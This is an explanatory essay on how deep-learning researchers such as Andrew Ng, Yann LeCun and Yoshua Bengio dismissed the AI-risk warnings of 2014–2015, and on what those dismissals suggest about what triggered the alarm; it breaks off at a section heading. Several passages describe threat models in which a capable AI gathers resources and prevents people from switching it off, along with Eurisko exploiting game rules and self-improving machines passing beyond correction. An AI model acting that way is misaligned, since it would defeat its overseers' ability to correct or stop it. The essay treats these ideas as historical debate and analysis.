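# Deep-learning researchers' dismissals of AI risk warnings in 2014–2015, and what they show about what triggered the alarm

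## The AI warnings of 2014–2015 and the question of what triggered them

Between May 2014 and January 2015, several famous people who did not build AI systems for a living warned that such systems might one day endanger humanity. They included the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. Their warnings came shortly after striking results in deep learning, a branch of AI research. Several leading deep-learning researchers replied that the danger was too remote to worry about. These researchers knew the results better than anyone, so their calm is evidence against the simple explanation, suggested by the timing, that the results caused the alarm.

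### Deep learning and its results up to 2015

Deep learning means training many-layered artificial neural networks on data. Each unit in a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. To train a network to tell cats from dogs, programmers feed in a labelled photograph, compare the network's output with the label, and use a procedure called backpropagation to work out which way to shift every weight so that the error shrinks a little. They repeat this millions of times instead of writing rules for telling the animals apart.

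Deep learning was decades old, and for most of that time it worked poorly. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker article about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, dates its improvement to about 2010, when large collections of data and cheap video-game processors became available. The same methods then began to work, without any great theoretical discovery.

The result that made other researchers take notice came in 2012 and concerned photographs. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper, describe a network with 60 million adjustable numbers, which they trained to sort 1.2 million pictures into 1,000 categories. On test pictures its single best guess was wrong 37.5% of the time, and the right label was missing from its five best guesses 17.0% of the time. That may not sound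 impressive, but it was far ahead of earlier methods, and in the 2012 contest on the same collection the approach cut the error rate nearly in half. By 2015, according to Khatchadourian, a Google network had an error rate of 4.8% on a common version of this test, against about 5% for people. (Sorting photographs into fixed categories is a narrow skill, and the comparison covers nothing else.)

Deep networks also changed speech recognition in the same years. In 2012 researchers from the major speech laboratories published a joint paper on using them to identify the sounds in recorded speech, which became the technique's first big industrial use. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that a machine able to describe pictures in words would need another cycle of basic research, which he expected to take at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that produced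 captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio told Khatchadourian that the system merely associated words with objects and did not understand what it saw.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, December 2013) presented a system, built at the British start-up DeepMind, that learned to play old Atari video games. Its input was the last four frames of the screen, shrunk to small grey images, and its only feedback was the score. For each possible move, the network estimated the points still to come, counting distant points for less. After each move, the training procedure pushed its estimate for that move towards the points just won plus the network's own best estimate for the next screen. The system moved at random at first, and over the first million frames it shifted to choosing the move with the highest estimate nine times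 in ten.

Mnih and colleagues used one design and one set of settings for all seven Atari games. The system beat every earlier method on six of them and a human expert on three. Its generality struck people in AI. IBM's chess program had beaten the world champion, but, as Khatchadourian remarks, it could not have beaten a three-year-old at noughts and crosses. The Atari system was limited too, and even in 2015 it failed hopelessly at anything that required long-range planning or knowledge of the world.

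On 27 January 2014 Google confirmed that it had bought DeepMind. It did not disclose the price, but *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), an AFP report, cites estimates of $400 million to $500 million. DeepMind's founders had set conditions for the sale, including an ethics board to oversee the work as it came closer to its goal.

All of these are capability results, meaning demonstrations that an AI system can do something it could not do before. They are the obvious candidates for what triggered the alarm.

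### The warnings

The worry was much older. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to "take control" at some point. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine clever enough to design better machines, which would design better ones still. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it stayed docile. Mainstream researchers paid little attention. Their field went through several AI winters, periods when funding and interest collapsed after AI failed to meet inflated expectations. Many researchers gave up on building a whole mind and worked on pieces such as vision or speech. Khatchadourian argues that this left the large question to outsiders. When the main professional body of AI researchers convened a panel on it in 2008–09, most participants were sceptical. Bart Selman of Cornell, one of the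 organisers, recalled the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen".

What began in 2014 was a public alarm, which reached newspapers and wealthy donors:

- 1 May 2014: Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Stephen Hawking*, an article for the newspaper The Independent, wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake ever. The four signatories were Hawking, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.
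- 3 July 2014: Oxford University Press published a book on the subject by Nick Bostrom, who ran a small institute at Oxford. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, asked whether people could set the starting conditions of a self-improving AI so as to survive what followed.
- 2 August 2014: Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) recounts.
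- 24 October 2014: at a symposium at MIT, Musk called AI probably the "biggest existential threat", and said that its builders were "summoning the demon".
- 2 December 2014: Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", as reported in BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.
- 11 January 2015: the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group that Tegmark helped to lead, released an open letter asking for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial"; Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced it. The letter grew out of a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January, and on 15 January Musk gave $10 million to pay for such research.
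- 28 January 2015: a reader on the website Reddit asked Gates how much of a threat machine superintelligence would be. He put himself "in the camp that is concerned", and added that he did not understand why some people were not. Cosmos printed the exchange.

In a newspaper article, Hawking and colleagues named self-driving cars, the computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy!, and telephone assistants such as Siri, but not image recognition or the Atari games. This is weak evidence of what prompted their warning, since people writing for a newspaper pick examples its readers know. Hawking's remark to the BBC answered a question about the new software that helped him to speak. Gates mentioned no result, and expected machines to do many jobs harmlessly for a few decades before their intelligence became a concern.

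Musk did talk about the speed of AI progress. In early October 2014, according to the bioethics news site Genethique, he said that nobody realised "how far and how quickly" AI had advanced. He could also follow the field through his investment in Vicarious, a company that hoped to build an artificial brain. He told the broadcaster CNBC that he wanted to "keep an eye" on what was going on.

### What the warners feared

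The dispute here concerns AI risk in a narrow sense, the danger that people lose control of very capable AI, with catastrophic results. The article in The Independent mentioned autonomous weapons and economic upheaval before turning to this danger. The four wrote there that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

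The argument relies mostly on two further terms. A superintelligence is a system far better than people at almost every intellectual task, whereas a human-level AI can do most intellectual or professional work about as well as a person. A machine has misaligned goals when its goals differ from what its makers intended, whether or not it is malicious or conscious.

A sufficiently capable machine with a harmless objective, such as winning a game, may find that it wins more reliably if it first gathers resources, invents new technology and makes sure that nobody can switch it off. Bostrom calls these instrumental goals, meaning steps that serve almost any final aim. The objective includes no concern for the people in the machine's way, so it may treat them, in Khatchadourian's comparison, as people treat ants. An owner can turn off a weak program with misaligned goals, but may not be able to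 turn off one that can outthink them.

Bostrom's book describes Eurisko, a program from 1981 that taught itself a naval war game and chose to field thousands of tiny, immobile ships, most of them expendable. It won a national tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and the next year it won again by making its damaged ships sink themselves. Eurisko was pursuing victory exactly as instructed, and the result was still grotesque. It could do no harm outside the game, so the case illustrates misaligned goals but is little evidence of how likely a dangerous version is.

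Bostrom's argument does not require a robot that becomes conscious and turns evil, though many readers took it that way. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage complained that Bostrom and his endorsers were widely mischaracterised. The endorsers were partly to blame. Musk spoke of demons, and at MIT he compared the AI he had in mind to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001*. Hawking and his co-authors opened their article with a new Hollywood film. A researcher who answers that "machines will not become evil" is therefore responding to something people really heard, but not to Bostrom's argument.

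### Triggers, and the calm of the researchers

A trigger is the event or change without which something would not have started when it did. Suppose a family has been saving for two years to replace an old car. On Monday the car fails to start, and on Tuesday they go to a dealer, where a salesman talks them into a larger model than they had planned. The breakdown is the trigger. The car's age and the savings are background conditions. They made the purchase possible, but they had been there for two years, so they cannot explain why it happened on Tuesday. The salesman is a cause of later growth, because he increased what the family spent but did not affect their decision to go to the dealer.

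Good's argument had been in print for half a century and Bostrom's institute was founded in 2005, so these look like background conditions for the alarm of 2014. Musk's $10 million arrived after the alarm had begun, so it can only have helped the alarm grow. The deep-learning results are harder to place. Bostrom was already working on what became *Superintelligence* when the sceptical panel met in 2009, three years before the image-recognition result, so that result cannot have prompted him to start writing. It may still have drawn readers to the book. Khatchadourian writes that the book struck a nerve "perhaps" because the field had recently made striking advances.

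But if the results were frightening in themselves, one would expect the deep-learning researchers who produced them to have been frightened first, and mostly they were not. "Deep-learning researchers" here means people who were building such networks in 2014–2015. Andrew Ng, one of the best known, compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Others in AI, outside deep learning, also sounded relaxed. The Week's *Bill Gates* noted that only days before Gates spoke, Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher at Microsoft, had said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks. Khatchadourian wrote that the people who say that AI is not a problem "tend to work in artificial intelligence".

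Journalists at the time treated this as evidence about the danger. For Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), the writer interviewed several researchers, including Yann LeCun of Facebook and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. He said he had chosen them for their experience, not for any opinion they had published. He found them unworried about a superintelligence taking anyone by surprise, and asked why the public should listen to Gates instead.

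A historian can draw a different conclusion from the same calm, about what caused the alarm. On this reading, a dismissal, meaning any public statement that AI risk does not deserve present worry or work, for whatever reason, is also evidence about the results of 2012–2014. The people best placed to judge those results saw nothing alarming in them, so something else must have triggered the alarm. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether the researchers were right about the danger. They could have been wrong about it and still have judged correctly what the new results did and did not show in 2014. It is also possible that they were right about the danger, but that the results frightened people who understood them less well.

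## Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the best-known reply to the warnings, that worrying about general AI (roughly what this report calls human-level AI) is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By December 2015, Krakovna (2015) was calling this his "famous statement" in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*.

Ng had helped build the kind of system that may have set off the alarm. He had taught AI at Stanford and led Google Brain, Google's deep-learning project. Harris (2015), in *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*, credits Google Brain with starting the mainstream interest in deep learning in 2012, when it showed that computers could teach themselves to recognise cats in YouTube videos. In 2014 Ng became chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. Garling (2015), in *Google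 Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, quotes him saying that Baidu often trained networks with tens of billions of connections. Baidu, like Google, had also built a network that wrote captions for pictures.

### The remark from 2015 to 2017

In the last week of January 2015, the same week Gates said he was concerned, Ng spoke at two conferences in California, one of them the Re-Work Deep Learning Summit in San Francisco. He talked there about unemployment. Hof (2015) reports in *Now, Even Artificial Intelligence Gurus Fret That AI Will Steal Our Jobs* that Ng said the United States took 200 years to go from 98% of its workers in farming to 2%, which left time to retrain the farmers' descendants. Ng said AI might bring a change of that size much faster. Self-driving cars could quickly put 5 million truck drivers out of work, and schools had never retrained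 large numbers of adults. He dismissed the warnings briefly, saying "Superintelligence is a distraction".

Garling asked Ng by email after the same summit whether AI was a threat. Ng answered that the fears about "evil killer robots" were overblown. Software was becoming more intelligent, he wrote, but that did not mean it was about to become sentient. He again named labour as the biggest problem, this time citing 3.5 million truck drivers. Mars does not come up in either account.

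Ng made the comparison in late February, in an interview for the website Fusion. Splinter republished the article as *The case against killer robots*. Ng said that he did not work on preventing AI from "turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Hundreds of years from now, he said, when people have colonised Mars, overpopulation there might be a serious problem, with pollution and many deaths, and someone might ask how he could fail to care about the dying. He replied that working on it now would not be productive. He said that some AI might turn evil in hundreds of years, or "maybe thousands of years from now—I don't know".

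In March Ng gave a keynote at the conference of Nvidia, whose processors ran much of deep learning. According to the abstract, printed by insideHPC (2015), deep learning had generated hype as it became more mainstream, people had linked it to everything "from world peace to evil killer robots", and Ng would separate the hype from the reality. The abstract is publicity, but it connects the alarm with the new popularity of deep learning, and it comes from the side that thought the alarm mistaken. Musk also spoke at the conference. Smith (2015), in *NVIDIA GTC 2015 Keynote Live Blog*, noted that Musk was more worried about "strong" AI than about specialised AI. Ng was building only specialised AI, so the two men did not disagree on that narrow point.

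Another version of Ng's remark, also from 2015, combines his January and February arguments. He began with the "big difference between intelligence and sentience", acknowledged that there could be a race of killer robots in the far future, and ended with the Mars comparison. A blog post, *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), quotes the remark without naming the occasion.

Krakovna, who helped organise a symposium on the technology's social effects at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2015, reports that Ng changed the comparison there from overpopulation on Mars to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun. In the same discussion, Ng endorsed long-term research on AI safety, saying it was not his cup of tea but that someone should be working on it.

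He repeated the line in San Francisco on 9 March 2016: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." He granted that robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, adds that he did not object to committees on the question but did not want to sit on one. He said AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years", and suggested a basic income or paying people to study. A year later, at Stanford's business school, he said he saw "no clear path" to sentient AI, which might take hundreds or thousands of years (Lynch 2017). He also accused people of using the hype about evil AI to whitewash the problem of lost jobs.

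Ng resigned from Baidu that month, as Robohub's *Baidu loses A.I. star Andrew Ng* (2017) reported. Afterwards he told a Harvard Business Review event that, as an "AI insider", he saw no clear path for AI "to surpass human-level intelligence", according to VentureBeat's *AI expert*. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook were quarrelling about AI risk at the time, and Gizmodo turned to Ng as "a real AI researcher". *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) used his words in a discussion of whether the United Nations should ban autonomous weapons, which is a separate issue from losing control of very capable AI. In its version Ng adds that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out".

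Ng therefore called different things remote at different times: superintelligence in January 2015, AI that turns evil in February, general AI in December, sentience in 2017 and then machines that surpass people. These differ a great deal, since a machine could outdo people at nearly every task without feeling anything. He gave the estimate of hundreds or thousands of years only for evil or sentient AI, and was vaguer about human-level AI. When the Fusion interviewer asked him to project the growth of computing forward by 40 years and say whether he foresaw sentient AI, Ng replied that human-level AI would need different algorithms. The interviewer remarked that he had not answered the question.

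### The argument by premises

Ng never set his reasoning out in steps, but the Fusion interview contains nearly all of it:

1. Human-level AI is very far off.
2. No path leads there from present software.
3. Nobody can do anything useful about its dangers yet.
4. Job loss matters more.
5. So people should not work on those dangers now.

Ng spoke with most authority on the missing path, and he gave technical reasons for it. He told Harris that almost all the economic value of AI came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from many paired examples to predict an output Y from an input X, such as whether an email is spam. He called this "such a narrow form of learning". People also learn by looking at the world when nobody supplies the answers, and the programs that attempted this were rudimentary. He told Fusion that systems translating between English and Chinese had taken in nearly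 all the existing parallel texts, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of that. People must therefore learn in a very different way.

This is a good argument against expecting human-level AI from the supervised learning of 2015, but it can't be used to predict when the other kinds of learning would arrive. Ng said researchers had not yet found "the right ideas", and that alone doesn't indicate how long finding them would take. He also told Harris that computing power and data drove much of the progress in machine learning, like the engine and fuel of a rocket, and that researchers were getting better at scaling up the engine.

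Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the article in The Independent, used an example from physics to answer people who saw no conceivable risk for centuries. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, confidently declared that nobody would ever extract atomic energy in a practical way. Russell wrote that "less than twenty-four hours" passed before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases neutrons that set off more. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post that answered the Fusion interview among others, quotes the passage.

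The Rutherford example is apt because he knew his subject as well as Ng knew deep learning. But it's a single case, picked because the expert was wrong, so it can't show how often experts this confident are wrong. The first atomic bomb also came twelve years after Szilard's idea, so there was some warning. AI experts had often made the opposite mistake of expecting progress too soon, and AI winters followed. Still, Tomaso Poggio's forecast that machines would need at least twenty years to caption pictures was proved wrong within a month.

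Ng also argued at NIPS that even superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, could not predict anything five years ahead, so longer forecasts were useless. Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics at Imperial College London and one of the symposium's organisers, replied that complete uncertainty beyond five years means nobody can rule out general AI in twenty. Shanahan's logic was right, and Ng's argument would make his own estimate of "hundreds of years" worthless too. Many of Ng's colleagues did not share that estimate. AI researchers in a survey published in 2014 put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50%.

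### Whether useful work was possible, and whether jobs mattered more

Ng told Fusion, "I don't know how to productively work on that", which was a fair description of his own position. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), one participant who thought about the danger a good deal conceded that, even after looking into the issue, the remark seemed accurate for the conventional meaning of "productive". Another pointed out that Ng's objection was simply that he saw no fruitful open problem.

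Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, named some problems at the same NIPS symposium:

- goal-system stability, meaning that a system keeps its intended goals as it changes;
- interruptibility, meaning that people can stop it;
- sandboxing, or running it in a closed environment from which it cannot affect the world;
- turning thought experiments, such as those in Bostrom's book, into exact mathematical problems.

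Legg's topics were specific enough for a graduate student to start on, and none of them required a human-level AI to exist first. That was enough to answer Ng's claim that nobody could usefully begin, even though in 2015 there was little evidence that work on any of the topics would succeed. Ng had by then more or less given up the claim himself, since he told the same symposium that someone should be doing long-term safety work, and his remaining point was only about how he preferred to spend his time.

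The claim about jobs has a different weakness. Even if job loss is the bigger problem, it doesn't follow that nobody should work on AI risk. Ng wanted governments, universities and business leaders to take up retraining, while research on interruptibility needs a few computer scientists. The two compete mainly for public attention, which is presumably why Ng talked about distraction and whitewash. He had a point there, since newspaper coverage of killer robots leaves less room for stories about truck drivers losing their jobs.

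Deep learning's results did alarm Ng, but about unemployment. He thought the technology might change society faster than the industrial revolution had, and he said so at some of the same events at which he played down AI risk. Hof found it alarming to hear this from someone in the field. Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Cornell who shared Ng's concern, said that if AI threatened humanity, it would be because "it does almost everything better than almost anyone". Lipson was talking about jobs, and he too rejected the fear of murderous machines. Yet such a machine would come close to the definition of superintelligence, and it is hard to see why its effects would be limited to the labour market.

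### "Evil" and "sentience"

Neither word describes Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals, which doesn't depend on malice. Russell's doesn't either; he wrote of "value misalignment" combined with increasingly capable systems that make decisions. A participant in the LessWrong discussion made the same correction, writing that "AIs don't turn evil." Another added that a machine might follow its program exactly and still cause trouble because the program didn't match what its programmers valued.

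Ng granted that software was becoming more intelligent but denied that it was becoming sentient. This distinction helps those warning about AI risk a little, because their worry requires only intelligence. A chess program, for example, can beat its opponent without feeling anything about him.

One LessWrong participant separated three questions that Ng's remarks run together: whether the Hollywood picture of malevolent robots is realistic, whether very capable AI is near, and whether greater intelligence brings good goals with it or a highly intelligent machine can pursue almost anything. Ng had answered no to the first two. The warners and their critics differed most in principle on the third, and the participant was not sure what Ng thought about it. Public talk of demons and HAL 9000 had invited Ng's answer, and the interviewer from Fusion asked him explicitly about "sentient AI." Because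 his dismissal was aimed at the film version of the danger, it is weak evidence that he had considered Bostrom's version and rejected it.

### What the picture of Mars takes for granted

Overpopulation on Mars would develop slowly. People would first have to land, then build settlements, then have children for generations. Anyone could count the inhabitants at each stage, and the colonists could change course while the problem grew. One undated version of the comparison, on the website Notable Quotes, ends with "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" Blumenthal and colleagues' version, with its "plenty of time", makes explicit the assumption that people will notice the danger when it appears and be able to deal with it then.

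The people who worried about AI doubted both that we would see the problem coming and that we could correct it in time. Machine intelligence has no measure comparable to a census, and a machine that can improve its own design might pass quickly from human-level AI to superintelligence, by which time correction may be impossible. The 2023 blog post makes a cruder version of the point about speed, that landing people on Mars is at best a steady process whereas AI accelerates.

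Ng can reasonably be defended on the grounds that AI may improve gradually, so that weaker systems misbehave in small ways before strong ones can do so in large ways. According to Slate Star Codex, David McAllester, a computer scientist in Chicago who took the danger seriously, expected the early stages of general AI to be safe and to provide a good test bed. In the LessWrong discussion, someone compared AI with fire, which burnt people but which nobody thought they should give up until they had proved it harmless. Others answered that fire does not improve its own functioning, and that on a planet covered in dry forest it would make sense to be careful with the first match. Ng's comparison is sound only if AI is more like ordinary fire than like that match, and his remarks don't address which it is.

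Four years later, Russell attacked the comparison in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article drawn from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that the comparison persuades readers because hardly anyone believes people will try to move billions of humans to Mars. But with AI, companies and governments were already putting huge resources into more capable systems. He proposed instead a comparison in which all of humanity prepares to emigrate to Mars and nobody has thought about air, water or food.

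Ng could have answered that in 2015 most of this money paid for better speech recognition and advertising, and that Baidu was not heading for general AI. That would be fair about Baidu, but DeepMind was openly aiming at general AI. How well Russell's comparison fits depends on whether the ordinary commercial work was also a step toward general AI, which returns to the dispute over whether there was a path from one to the other.

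### What waiting costs

Russell's main objection, which does not depend on the Mars comparison, was that the right time to start on a problem depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin. The fact that a problem is far off is therefore not enough to support Ng's conclusion. The asteroid differs from AI in a way that favours Ng, because astronomers could calculate its path and engineers would know roughly what they had to do.

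A calculation with round numbers illustrates how much depends on the dates. Suppose that precautions take 20 years to develop and that the median arrival date for human-level AI is 2040. If work starts in 2030, the precautions will be ready in 2050, by which time human-level AI will probably have arrived. If work had started in 2015, they would have been ready in 2035, five years before the median date.

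If Ng's "hundreds of years" means two hundred and applies to human-level AI, such a machine would be built in 2215. Precautions that are ready in 2050 would then be 165 years early, so waiting would do no harm. It might even help, because people who start later would know more about the kind of machine they have to control.

Most people in 2015 could not have been sure of either estimate. For someone who was 90% confident in Ng's time scale and gave the other 10% to the median of 2040, the chance that a start in 2030 is too late is a little over 5%, a tenth of a little over one half. The risk is smaller for anyone who doubts that human-level AI would be dangerous without precautions. But if starting too late would be catastrophic, a risk of a few per cent easily justifies the salaries of some researchers. Waiting seems safe only to someone almost certain that human-level AI is centuries away,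 and Ng had added "I don't know" when he gave that time scale.

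## The rebuttals by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, and Yoshua Bengio, who led a large group at the University of Montreal, also played down the danger. Both had trained neural networks long before the method became fashionable. LeCun had developed the convolutional network, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used in 2012. It passes the same small set of weights over every part of an image. FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, a selection of his replies to readers in May 2014, includes his reminder that a commercial system for reading cheques had relied on such a network in 1996.

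Journalists often grouped these two with people who had never trained a deep network. In *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, a Fortune article, Sherman (2015) collected reassurances from an economist who talked about jobs, an ethicist who talked about drones, and three people from computing, none of them a deep-learning researcher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that worked on AI risk, found most of the coverage surprisingly thoughtful but doubted that the arguments reached readers. In *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), it wrote that most people probably learned only that Hawking found AI scary, and that the result was more "a referendum on people's positive or negative associations with the word 'AI'" than a debate about Bostrom's claims.

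The reports of calm mix up at least five claims:

1. People will never lose control of AI.
2. The danger is far off.
3. Nobody can do useful work on it yet.
4. The feared mechanism is wrong, because intelligence does not bring a will of its own.
5. The alarm itself does harm.

A person can hold one of these claims without the others. Someone who expects the danger in fifty years may want research to start now, and someone who thinks the alarm is harmful may still think the danger is real. The claims also differ in what they reveal about deep learning. "It is far off" is a judgement about how much the results of 2012–2014 had changed, whereas "Intelligence does not bring a will" would have been as strong or weak an argument in 1990.

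### Never, or only far off

Hardly anyone said that AI would never become a threat. Jeff Hawkins, whose company Numenta built software modelled on the brain's cortex, came close. Sherman quotes him as saying "There is no existential threat", and he also ruled out an intelligence explosion. But he added that this was the reality "for the coming decades" and that people could easily change direction if a new threat appeared. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University who studied learning from reward, called predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic. He worried about algorithmic traders crashing the economy and about power grids overreacting and cutting off large numbers of people.

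Eric Horvitz of Microsoft mentioned the long-term prospect of losing control of certain kinds of intelligence, according to the fuller version of his remark in Sherman's article, but said he did not think it would happen because "we will be very proactive" in how people put AI systems to use. He was predicting that precautions would succeed, and somebody has to work those out first, so his remark is hardly a dismissal in the sense used here. It sounded like the firmest one of all in the week when Gates declared himself concerned, because papers reported that Horvitz "fundamentally" saw no great risk.

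Most of the others said AI was far off, but they meant very different timescales. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle and, like Feigenbaum, did not come from deep learning, told him that nobody responsible would expect anything like real AI within five to ten years. He thought most computer scientists would see no reason why it should not arrive within a million years. Both Ng's estimate of centuries and the survey that put even odds on 2040 fit within that range. Etzioni also said that he might be wrong and would not rule it out, but that as a scientist he wanted to see the evidence.

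LeCun's position, or at least his wording, changed between 2014 and 2016. In May 2014, two weeks after Hawking and his co-authors published their article, a Reddit user asked him about efforts to make AI "friendly" in advance. He replied that machines clever enough to threaten humanity's existence were still "very, very far" off, which left time to think, "but it's a problem we have to take very seriously", as people had with nuclear technology and biotech. In 2015 he told an engineering magazine that some things are so far out that people can write science fiction about them but have no reason to worry just now. In February 2016 he wrote on Facebook that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely, and that any risk "wouldn't be for another few decades".

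If a few decades means three, counting from 2016 gives 2046, six years after the survey's median date for human-level AI. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, wrote in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016) that LeCun was probably right about the date, but had phrased it as though he were disagreeing with someone when Muehlhauser and Bostrom had been saying the same thing all along. If the two sides agreed on the date, something else explains why LeCun was calm in 2016.

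His dismissal of the warnings came partly from how he expected AI to arrive. He told Reddit users that it would not happen "one day out of the blue", that progress would give people time to think, and that AI would be about as disruptive as indoor plumbing, vaccines, the car or the internet. Dileep George, a co-founder of the company Vicarious, had a similar view. In January 2015, Popular Science printed a line above George's answer to the effect that nobody would create superintelligence "suddenly or by accident".

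Bostrom's reply to this did not depend on a machine rewriting itself overnight. He described to Khatchadourian a field that spends decades working its way up to the intelligence of a mouse, then of a chimpanzee, then, after enormous labour, of a village idiot. The brains of the village idiot and the scientific genius are almost identical, so the last step might be short. Even gradual progress might therefore raise no alarm until machines were one step from superintelligence. But Bostrom had no measurements to show that machine progress would follow the differences between brains.

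### Bengio's technical reasons

Popular Science asked Bengio in January 2015 whether AI research was inherently dangerous and whether superintelligence was inevitable. A heading above his answers cites a researcher as saying that people in the field would be "baffled" to build a machine with the intelligence of a mouse in the near future, and were far from even that. The journalist added that Bengio left the more distant future open.

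A year later he explained his view more fully in an interview, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016), saying that some people were "grossly overestimating" progress. He attributed the striking results to many years of small steps and to mundane things like more data and computing power. Machines still needed people to label their examples, he said, even to mark which parts of a street scene were pedestrians and which were road, and neither people nor animals learn like that. "We're missing something big," he said. He added that no system could read a paragraph and then answer any reasonable question about it.

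Knight also asked about the idea that an AI could begin to improve itself and then become hard to control. Bengio answered that nobody was building AI that way. A machine that learns does improve itself, he said, but "very, very slowly, and in very specialized ways". A network that learns to sort cats from dogs, for example, gets better at that task, but it doesn't change the training procedure that people wrote or learn anything that would help it write a better one. I. J. Good's argument requires a machine that can do its designers' job, which this network can't.

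This was a correct description of the systems of 2016, and Bengio was in an excellent position to give it, but it doesn't cover a later system that can write programs. In *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a LessWrong discussion of the interview, a commenter complained that Bengio had dealt thoroughly with imminent catastrophe but that the interview left out catastrophe that is further off. That seems fair, although Knight's questions were mostly about the present, and when he asked whether it was important to think now about the eventual consequences, Bengio's first word was "Absolutely".

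The results had not frightened Bengio, but he thought they had frightened others. AI had been a disappointment for so many years, he said, that fear of it was new. Now people could see demonstrations in which a machine produced English or described a picture, and they connected these with the science fiction they had seen and became afraid. On this account, the results set off the fear in people who could see what the systems did but not how. Bengio's own calm is therefore poor evidence that the results did not cause the alarm. His explanation is a guess about other people's minds, though, and Hawking and Gates had not mentioned any such demonstration.

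### Whether to work on it now

Etzioni went furthest here. He told Khatchadourian that he had explored the question decades earlier, in a brief paper, and had concluded that it was too remote to think about productively. He conceded that the field would one day have to face deep philosophical problems. His demand for evidence is a reasonable response to the claim that AI is near. But as with Ng's estimate, a small chance of being wrong about the date is enough reason to start safety research, and Etzioni had admitted that he might be wrong.

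Musk had said that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and had taken "great steps to ensure safety". He had invested in Vicarious to keep an eye on the field, so Popular Science asked Vicarious how much time and money it spent on guarding against superintelligence. The journalist concluded from the reply by D. Scott Phoenix, the company's other founder, that it was doing nothing and wasn't considering the subject. So one company that Musk was watching did not share his worry. But LeCun didn't think Vicarious was a good place to watch the field from. He had called it "mostly hype" in May 2014, because it had published nothing about its technology and its only demonstration was far behind what an ordinary convolutional network could do. Although the press presented George and Phoenix as experts on learning machines, their calm is therefore poor evidence of what deep-learning researchers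 thought of their own results.

LeCun's view is harder to pin down. "We have time to think about how to deal with it" can mean that thinking should begin or that it can wait. According to one listener's summary of a recorded discussion, he said that people should talk about the danger but not act on it, because there was some risk but less than the public believed. Bengio was friendlier to the research. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, written years later, he remembered thinking it good that some people studied AI safety, while he was content to carry on with his own work. People tend to remember such things in their own favor, but his account fits the answer he gave Knight. *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"* (2015), a blog post, lists both men among the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open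 letter, together with Hinton, Horvitz and Etzioni. The letter was broad enough for people with quite different views to sign, so a signature shows little more than that the signer did not think all such research was pointless.

In the LessWrong discussion, a doctoral student from Bengio's laboratory wrote that he had talked with Bengio about the issue several times and that Bengio's views had shifted, as had LeCun's and Ng's. Another participant thought the three were "skeptical in different ways", with Ng the most dismissive about timing.

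### Intelligence and autonomy

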